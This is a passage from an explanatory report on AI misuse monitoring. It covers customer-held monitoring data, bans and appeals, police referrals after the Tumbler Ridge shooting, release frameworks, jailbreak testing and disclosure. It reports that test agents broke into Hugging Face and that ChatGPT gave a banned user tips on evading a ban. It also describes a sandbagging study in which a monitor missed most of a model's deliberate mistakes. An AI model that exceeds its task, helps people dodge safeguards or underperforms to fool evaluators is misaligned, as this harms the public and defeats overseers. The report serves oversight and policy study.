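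That would be a much stronger guarantee than a policy, because the customer could check it before handing anything over. But the customer would still need to know that the approved program sends out only a category and a severity. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Providers want to change their detectors quickly when attackers find a way around them. Monitoring will lag behind the attackers if a customer's experts have to inspect every new version, but the attestation gives them little assurance if they approve new versions automatically.

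In 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The order didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. The new systems keep a copy of the conversations for the length of the monitoring window, and neither company has said whether a court could obtain that copy in a case against the provider.

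How strong the objection is depends on which records the customer already kept. For a bank that kept every prompt in its own archive, storing the monitoring data there adds little exposure. For a law firm that deliberately kept no copy, storing the data creates a collection of privileged material that an intruder could steal or an opponent in court could demand.

### When the customer is the abuser

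A customer that reviews its own flags may, however, be responsible for the misuse. How much this matters depends on who is misusing the account. If a thief has stolen the company's key, the company wants to know, and its security team can recognise unfamiliar traffic better than a reviewer at the provider could. The monitoring data should be kept in a separate cloud account, though, because many of the thieves in Google's cases had cloud credentials and might have been able to delete both the evidence and the alert. If an employee is responsible, self-review works as long as someone independent of that employee receives the flags.

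Relying on a business to review flags and store conversations fails when the business itself is the offender. It could dismiss every flag as a false alarm or delete the stored conversations. The Chinese studio that had Claude impersonate people on its dating apps is very unlikely to have reported itself. The platform that served researchers working on chikungunya had already used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide what the researchers were asking.

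OpenAI's design partly addresses this, because OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each alert. Repeated severe alerts about biological weapons would give it grounds to suspend the account, whatever the customer said. But a vaccine laboratory might set off the same alerts, and OpenAI could not tell the laboratory from an abuser unless the customer agreed to share content. Refusal would be suspicious from some businesses but entirely proper from a law firm. OpenAI could move the customer to Safety Retention, but it has to give notice first, which would give an abuser time to leave.

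Anthropic's announcement says that flags go to the customer, whose "people take it from there", but not what happens if the customer does nothing. Anthropic could act on a serious flag without reading any text if its systems also kept a count of flags by account and category. Whether EFS keeps such a count matters more for catching dishonest customers than where the data is stored.

Customer-held storage also makes it harder to connect accounts at different organisations. If activity like the Iranian phishing operator's ran through 16 businesses that each held their own data, the provider would probably have only short signals and account details to compare, and each business would see only its own share of the activity.

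Eligibility rules reduce these risks considerably. A large bank has regulators, a compliance department and much to lose, so letting it review its own flags seems reasonable. The risk is higher with companies that resell access or build products for others, because the user may be several contracts away from anyone the provider has checked. Anthropic already lets certain products built on Claude offer the temporary ZDR arrangement to their own eligible business customers, and is working to extend this to more products.

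## Warnings, suspensions, bans and appeals

The provider has to decide what to do about a flagged account, whoever reviews the flag. Anthropic can warn users, suspend them or end their access if they break its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported countries. OpenAI has similar options and describes them in more detail.

### From a warning to a closed account

A warning from OpenAI does not by itself restrict the account. It tells the user that activity on the account may break the rules, such as an attempt to bypass the safety filters or misuse of an API key. For some violations, OpenAI sets a deadline in the warning and may close the account if the user has not fixed the problem by then.

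On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

OpenAI permanently closes accounts for violations such as child exploitation, fraud and facilitating violence. Discussing a sensitive subject is not enough on its own to lose an account. Some users also lose access without breaking any rule, because OpenAI suspects their account was stolen or because they missed a deadline to prove their age.

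OpenAI uses software to flag potential violence and trained reviewers to assess the flags, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. OpenAI's general guide to warnings and closures does not specify when a person makes the decision, so someone banned for spam cannot assume that anybody read their prompts.

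OpenAI gives the reason and the next steps in its notice, usually an email with an appeal link. Users who can't open the email can appeal a warning or a closure through an online form. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager over violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. OpenAI is working on a similar notice for pauses.

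### One label for each end user

These steps are designed for accounts that belong to one person, which API accounts rarely do. With the safety identifiers described earlier, OpenAI can act against one of a customer's end users without knowing who that user is. In the programmer's case, only the firm that built the coding assistant could match her identifier to her name.

OpenAI allows identifiers of up to 128 characters, so a SHA-256 hash, which has 64 characters in hexadecimal, fits. The firm has to send the identifier separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces, because it does not carry over. For visitors who have not signed in, the firm can use a session ID. If it hashes email addresses, it should include a secret value in the hash so that nobody can test guessed addresses against the result.

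According to OpenAI's guides, an organisation usually gets seven days' warning before it loses access to the model under the general safety checks, whereas under *Cybersecurity checks* the loss of access itself lasts seven days.

| | General safety checks | Cybersecurity checks |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer sees | An error and a warning email | An error with the code "cyber_policy" |
| What the seven days measure | The usual time to stop the requests | The length of the suspension |
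| Action against one end user | A block on the identifier after a high-confidence violation | Temporary loss of access, after warnings and human review |
| Way back | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier | Wait, or ask support to restore access sooner |

OpenAI currently blocks identifiers for suspicious biological or chemical activity. For customers with zero data retention, its cyber checks can also stop individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

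### A firm with 50,000 users

Suppose five of the coding assistant's 50,000 users keep asking it for malware. Without identifiers, OpenAI sees only a single account sending bad requests, and suspending the organisation for seven days would cut off all 50,000 users. Identifiers would let OpenAI suspend only those five.

User identifiers also help OpenAI tell abuse from error. If each user sends 20 requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, a firm with 50,000 users will produce about 100 false alarms a day. A firm with 50 users would produce one every ten days. OpenAI's guides don't specify whether its thresholds are counts or shares of traffic. If they are counts, a large customer could reach them through size alone. When each request has a user identifier, OpenAI can see that the false alarms mostly belong to different people, while a real offender will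 collect many flags in a day.

An identifier is only as reliable as the firm's registration system. If the firm computes identifiers from email addresses, a blocked user can get a new identifier by signing up with a new address. OpenAI therefore asks customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and it may still cut off the customer's whole organisation if violations continue.

A wrongly suspended end user cannot appeal to OpenAI herself because she has no account with it. If the cyber checks suspend the programmer over her login question, the firm has to contact OpenAI's support staff for her. If the general checks block her identifier, the firm could restore her access by giving her a new one, but to OpenAI this would look like letting a banned user back in. A human needs to review a block before it is imposed if OpenAI cannot lift it, but OpenAI's guides mention this review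 only for the cyber suspensions.

### What the customer has to do

The provider and the customer have to share the work of preventing abuse, because the provider can see patterns in the traffic and the customer knows the users. OpenAI suggests that customers link each user's login to an existing Google or LinkedIn account, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. It also recommends publishing an email address or form for reporting problems and assigning someone to read the reports.

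A customer can also route OpenAI's notices about individual identifiers to its own investigation or support team. That team should be able to look up the identifier, read the requests in the customer's audit trail and decide whether the cause was abuse, a mistake or a stolen account. It then has to suspend the user if necessary and explain how to contest the decision. To keep banned users out, the customer can compare payment cards, devices and verified phone numbers, though people who share a card or an office computer will sometimes match too.

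If OpenAI sends a notice about one user in 1,000 each year, a firm with 50,000 users would receive about one notice a week, which an existing employee could handle. A service with five million users would receive almost 14 a day and would need a dedicated team with written procedures.

Approval for trusted access leaves more of this work with the customer. According to OpenAI, it "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". A customer whose agents run security tests is supposed to check every sensitive action against the agreed targets before the agent takes it. If nobody is available to review the action, the agent should not go ahead.

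### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 10.6 overturned bans for every 100 appeals.

Reviewing 63,000 bans a day at five minutes each would take more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts, so Anthropic almost certainly automates most of these decisions. Reviewing the appeals at the same pace would take about 23 people. Human review is therefore much more practical for appeals than for initial bans, but it helps only users who appeal.

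The 3.5% figure reflects who complains, so it is not an error rate. Someone who registers thousands of fraudulent accounts expects to lose them and has little reason to contest each ban. A person who loses a free account by mistake may simply open another or switch to ChatGPT. Some people who broke the rules appeal anyway.

The 10.6% covers only the bans that users chose to contest, which are probably much more likely to be mistakes than the rest. Reviewers can also reject valid appeals or accept invalid ones. The bans and appeals may also come from different periods, since a user banned in December could appeal in January.

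If Anthropic overturned only wrongful bans, the total number of wrongful bans would be:

overturned bans / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic's published figures are consistent with both 105,000 wrongful bans (0.9% of all bans) and 840,000 (7.4%), depending on how many wrongly banned users appeal and how many of them succeed. The lower number is correct if half appeal and 80% of those succeed, and the higher if a tenth appeal and half of those succeed.

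A random sample of bans would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If independent reviewers re-examined 1,000 random bans and found 20 mistakes, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Across 11.4 million bans, a 2% error rate would mean 228,000 accounts banned by mistake. Anthropic would also need to report bulk-registered accounts separately, because a huge number of easy, correct bans can hide a high error rate among ordinary customers.

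In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such cases, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic sent 15,079, most of them after matching a file to known abuse material. OpenAI's total is over eight times as high, probably because it has many more users, and OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about one person. The totals therefore don't show which company is better at finding offenders.

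### Bans that users dispute

Individual complaints are weak evidence of how often mistakes happen, but they show where an appeal can fail. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, alabunskiy wrote that OpenAI had closed a company's API account that was used only for a chat, a search and a recommendation demo on the company's website. The user suspected a leaked key. According to the post, OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard reply and did not say what it had found. Outsiders cannot verify the post, but a leaked key is a plausible explanation because thieves often resell stolen keys.

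In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes being warned while using Codex for what he considered normal business software. His appeal explained the project, but the response did not identify the prompt or rule involved, or what he should avoid in future. He pointed out that developers routinely build login systems, backups and data exports. Attackers need similar components, and the Iranian phishing operator disguised his work as ordinary web development, so a system looking for patterns could easily confuse legitimate and malicious work.

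As with failed identity checks, a precise explanation could help an offender next time, but some explanation is still justified. The date, the general category of violation and the name of the API key would let an honest company check its logs for signs that the key was stolen, and a thief already knows when they used it. OpenAI asks people who appeal to include the dates of any suspected break-in and what they did to secure the account. A company will struggle to provide these details if it doesn't know which requests caused the ban.

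### When a provider tells the police

Most bans involve only the provider and the user. OpenAI investigates further when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.

Reports of suspected child abuse material go separately to NCMEC, which reviews them and sends them to the police. Governments can also request data directly. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for users' content and disclosed data in response to 62. It received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. In the first half of 2026, requests for content rose to 146 and emergency requests to 28.

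Deciding whether to volunteer information is harder than answering a legal order, because the provider has to judge someone's intentions from text. People write violent fiction, describe nightmares and say things in anger. If the provider doesn't report a real threat, people may die. But a mistaken referral can send armed police to an innocent person's home, and people who fear this may stop discussing violent thoughts they need help with.

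### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

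Other accounts suggest that OpenAI's staff disagreed about this. Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated a referral. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act. These allegations are untested, and the province relies on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI is challenging an order from the province's privacy regulator to hand over documents, which could show outsiders more of what the company knew.

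The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to ChatGPT with a second account after OpenAI banned her first. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but the company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a later investigation that found ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban. A ban can therefore make a dangerous user harder to watch, because a provider that doesn't notice the user's return can't link the new account to the conversations that first caused concern.

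### How OpenAI changed its referrals

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under its current rules. The main change is that reviewers no longer expect a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. But the revised criteria don't help with old cases unless someone reopens them. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged over the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

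OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. These measures address different failures. For example, a direct contact speeds up a referral that OpenAI has decided to make, but it would have made no difference in June 2025, when OpenAI decided not to make one.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, more than the number of government requests for content it received in the whole first half of the year. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests and gave no figure for earlier quarters. The total therefore cannot show how much OpenAI's practice changed after Tumbler Ridge.

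One of the two cases that OpenAI cited as evidence of success concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or whether he was responding to something it had written. The arrest may have saved a child's life, but it does not show that the referral was correct.

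OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, but has not said which figures it will include. Police forces' assessments of the referrals would help measure false alarms. To measure missed cases, OpenAI would have to count the people its reviewers considered but did not refer, and who later committed serious violence. It could learn of many of these cases only from the police or the news, as it did with the second account in Tumbler Ridge.

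## Testing the safeguards and deciding to release

Bans and police referrals limit harm after a model is released. To decide whether to release it, the provider has to judge the model and its safeguards together, because a model that is safe behind strong classifiers may be unsafe without them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a written framework for deciding whether to release a model, and all four follow roughly the same sequence. The provider measures what the model could do if misused, assigns a risk level and builds safeguards to match. It then attacks those safeguards, fixes the weaknesses and gives the results to whoever approves the release. Providers often open access in stages.

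### Who sets the level and who signs off

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as at release.

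OpenAI's staff set out the evidence in an internal safeguards report. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on that report, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes one such report, leaving out details that could help attackers.

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determines how the new model changes the company's latest assessment of overall risk. Anthropic defines two tiers of cyberattack capability. Tier 1 models can help with known techniques but still depend on people for large operations, while Tier 2 models can run whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but still thought it capable enough to justify blocking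 offensive uses in the public version.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first rate the model without its safeguards. After the safeguards are in place, one of them approves the release, asks for more tests or demands further protection. Meta also requires a preliminary assessment before it tries out a more capable model on a small percentage of users. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to accept the safety argument for any model that reached one of its "critical capability levels" before general release.

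All four companies approve their own models. Outside testers supply evidence but cannot block a release. The companies' levels are also hard to compare. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at its lower level even though the model could turn most known Firefox crashes into working exploits, while OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level.

### Measuring what a model can do

A model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's tests of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the warning threshold of 80%, which was the experts' consensus score. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, Astra's score rose to 90%. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High.

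Models can also score well by remembering published answers. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

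OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra real targets, with the source code and a goal but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it gained full control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its attacks succeeded on a fully hardened target.

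OpenAI was right to give more weight to its own successes. A working exploit shows that the model can build one, whereas a failed test may only mean that the testers stopped too early or gave the model poor tools.

Biology is harder to judge because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of its new Critical-level tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and Astra fell below all of these thresholds. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5 was closer. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

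All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise cannot show how they would have ranked without it, and the sample is small. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its higher biology level but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company therefore kept frontier biology research out of Fable 5.

### Fable 5: two months from restricted to public

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of how well it found and exploited flaws on its own. By June, the company was ready to offer a slightly stronger model, Fable 5, to the general public, so the wider release depended on the safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

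These staff trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, used automated attackers to look for ways past the classifiers, and added those attacks to the training data. They concentrated on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

Outside testers then tried to break the safeguards. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other organisations also found none (Quartz, 2026). But UK AISI made progress towards one in its initial testing period, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*.

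Finding no universal jailbreak is a weaker result than it sounds. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate of λ an hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is:

e^(−λT)

This chance is 5% when λ is 3/T. After 1,000 hours without a success, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as one success every 333 hours. At that rate, 200 people of similar skill who each spent ten hours a week attacking the released model could succeed about six times a week. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to establish that.

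Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same testing programme counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. This does not contradict Anthropic, because a jailbreak can work without being universal. The counts show large progress between models, although they don't measure how much harm each jailbreak allows, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the testers had finished.

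### Why OpenAI held back Astra

Reports that OpenAI paused Astra over cyber risk combine two separate events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The company then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause also delayed its training.

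The other event was OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI suspended internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed the release of one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company could control, but weakened that promise in February 2026.

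OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after Hugging Face and partly because of extra safety work. The pause covered some training and internal use, and OpenAI kept one large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August.

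### What changed before Astra opened

OpenAI first made the model itself harder to jailbreak. With the outside classifiers switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also trained a stricter mode in which the model refuses most dual-use security work.

Astra also has a monitor to catch the model attacking something without any user asking it to, a danger that earlier safeguards largely did not address. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. It runs while the model works, so some harm can happen before it steps in. It does not cover Astra on Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces, and for some requests through the newer interface it can raise an alert but not stop the task.

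OpenAI then tested the complete system by attacking it. In one part of this testing, automated attackers used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. They could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits. OpenAI added defences against these jailbreaks. Four private firms also tested the safeguards and could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The firms had less inside information than OpenAI's own testers, which may partly explain the difference in results.

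SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's stricter safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

Access to the most sensitive abilities opened more slowly. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work for a small group of testers first and for Daybreak Blue customers later. In its tests, Blue raised the share of demonstration exploits that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%, but Astra still completed only 3.5% of the most advanced requests. These results show that Blue makes a great difference to ordinary defensive work, which the earlier results for GPT-5.6 Sol had left unclear.

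Astra's Critical rating does not automatically apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released separately. In early September, Daybreak Red customers still got GPT-5.6-Cyber, as OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* shows. OpenAI had rated that model below Critical, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Cyber under the separate approval and network restrictions described earlier. In September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and an agent product to Astra's system card, but not GPT-6 Cyber, so the card does not show what level OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber or why OpenAI approved it.

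### What a passed test leaves unknown

Safeguard tests show whether particular attackers, with a given amount of time and access, got past a particular version of the safeguards. They are good for comparing models, since the same prompts can be run on each, but much worse at predicting how often a safeguard will fail in public use, where attackers choose their own methods and keep trying for months.

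A more troubling problem is that a model could get a lower risk level than it should by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a capability test. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

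OpenAI has not reported Astra sandbagging unprompted, and a model that deliberately underperformed to look harmless would have been very unlikely to receive a Critical rating in cybersecurity. The finding matters more for biology and AI research, where Astra scored below the top thresholds and OpenAI relied on those scores reflecting the model's actual capabilities.

UK AISI also had too little time to complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra during long tasks. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not give UK AISI the later Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's results for Mythos 5 are therefore not direct evidence about Mythos 5.1.

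### A readiness checklist

The two releases, and the frameworks behind them, suggest what a provider should have in place before opening a model:

1. Capability results from a version without safeguards, or with refusals counted as successes, on at least some material the model cannot have seen.
2. A named person or group with the authority to refuse the release, and a written record of the evidence they saw.
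3. Results from attackers who had more access than an ordinary user, with the hours they spent and the jailbreaks they found.
4. Enough staff for launch and afterwards. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team beforehand and later set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.
5. Computing capacity for monitoring. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that its internal monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it watched.
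6. A way to switch the model off, for one account, feature or country as well as for everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it had to suspend Fable 5 for all of them.
7. A rule for using that switch when the facts are unclear. For internal work, OpenAI expects its staff to pause a task if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.
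8. A way back for users the safeguards wrongly stop. OpenAI warned that Astra's could interrupt work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks sent through the API simply stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).
9. Conditions for widening access, and for withdrawing it.

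Providers have been weakest on the last two. OpenAI promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions and expand access to Astra, but set no target error rate or date for either. The API gap in item 8 is serious for a business that runs software overnight, because nobody may notice until morning that a task has stopped, although OpenAI does let enterprise customers receive automatic alerts.

### Whether open-weight models make this pointless

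This work offers protection only while attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. Open-weight models lack most of these controls and have tended to match hosted models after a delay. On this view, a provider that tests its safeguards for months gains a few months of protection at best, while defenders put up with wrongful blocks. Critics quoted by Improve the News similarly complain that classifiers delay the problem rather than solve it. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the Amazon findings, which lends this view some support.

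The usual reply is that defenders can use the delay. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and a flaw that someone has already repaired is no use to an attacker whose model arrives six months later. How much the delay is worth depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose that defenders have the stronger model from the start and that half of the remaining flaws disappear every h months. After a delay of L months, the share still open is:

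(1/2)^(L/h)

After a six-month delay, 12.5% of the flaws remain if h is two months, which might be the case for a browser that updates itself. If h is 12 months, which might be the case for hospital equipment or factory controls, 71% remain. The calculation also assumes that defenders can use the model during the delay. They lose much of the benefit if its safeguards block them too, so the reply depends on how well trusted-access schemes give them access.

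Contrary to the objection, the delay also recurs because providers keep releasing stronger models. If hosted safeguards hold, attackers stay several months behind the best available tools, even though each ability eventually spreads. Anthropic's limit on finding flaws already depends on what other widely available models can do, so it should loosen as open-weight models improve.

Each month of delay is probably worth more in biology, because the possible harm is much greater, but defenders can do less with it. Vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build, far longer than a browser patch, so a few months would help little unless safeguards on open-weight models also improved. Meta's framework does at least cover open releases, and Meta promises to update its published risk assessment if it moves a model from closed to open. Meta would have to get that assessment right before release,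 because it could not recall the files afterward.

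## Responding when a safeguard fails

A provider that hosts its own model can repair or withdraw it, and should expect to have to. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The UK AI Security Institute had already found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

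When someone reports a failure, the provider has to receive the report, reproduce the failure and judge how severe it is. The provider then contains the problem, repairs the safeguard, notifies others and restores whatever it switched off.

To reproduce a jailbreak, the provider should run the reported method and close variants of it on the live system, because a fix that blocks only the original wording is easy to evade. The provider should also send the same requests to weaker models. If those models give the same answers, the jailbreak has gained an attacker very little.

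Containment limits the harm while the provider repairs the safeguard, which may take weeks if it involves retraining a classifier. The provider might suspend the accounts involved, widen a classifier's safety margin, route all requests on a subject to a weaker model or take the model offline. If the jailbreak is severe, the provider can't wait for a full investigation before acting. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

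The provider may also need to warn other developers, since some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement for this purpose in March 2025. Governments may need to know too, and the law requires reports of some incidents.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Outsiders often have trouble with the first step, reporting the failure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings against criteria they cannot see. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic gives participants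 free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers.

Anthropic's ordinary security bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, which can be reported by email instead. After the events of June 2026, the company also opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

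Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label a bad answer but had nowhere to explain the method that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

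Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense until the developer has repaired the safeguard, because criminals could use it. Secrecy is much harder to justify afterwards, and an NDA is dangerous if it leaves a researcher unsure whether they may warn another developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo and an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it works only if developers choose to respond.

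### Four days from launch to shutdown

The fullest public example of a response followed Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anthropic had told the US government about the release several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That week, researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. Amazon had no trouble reaching the developer. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and told Anthropic first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

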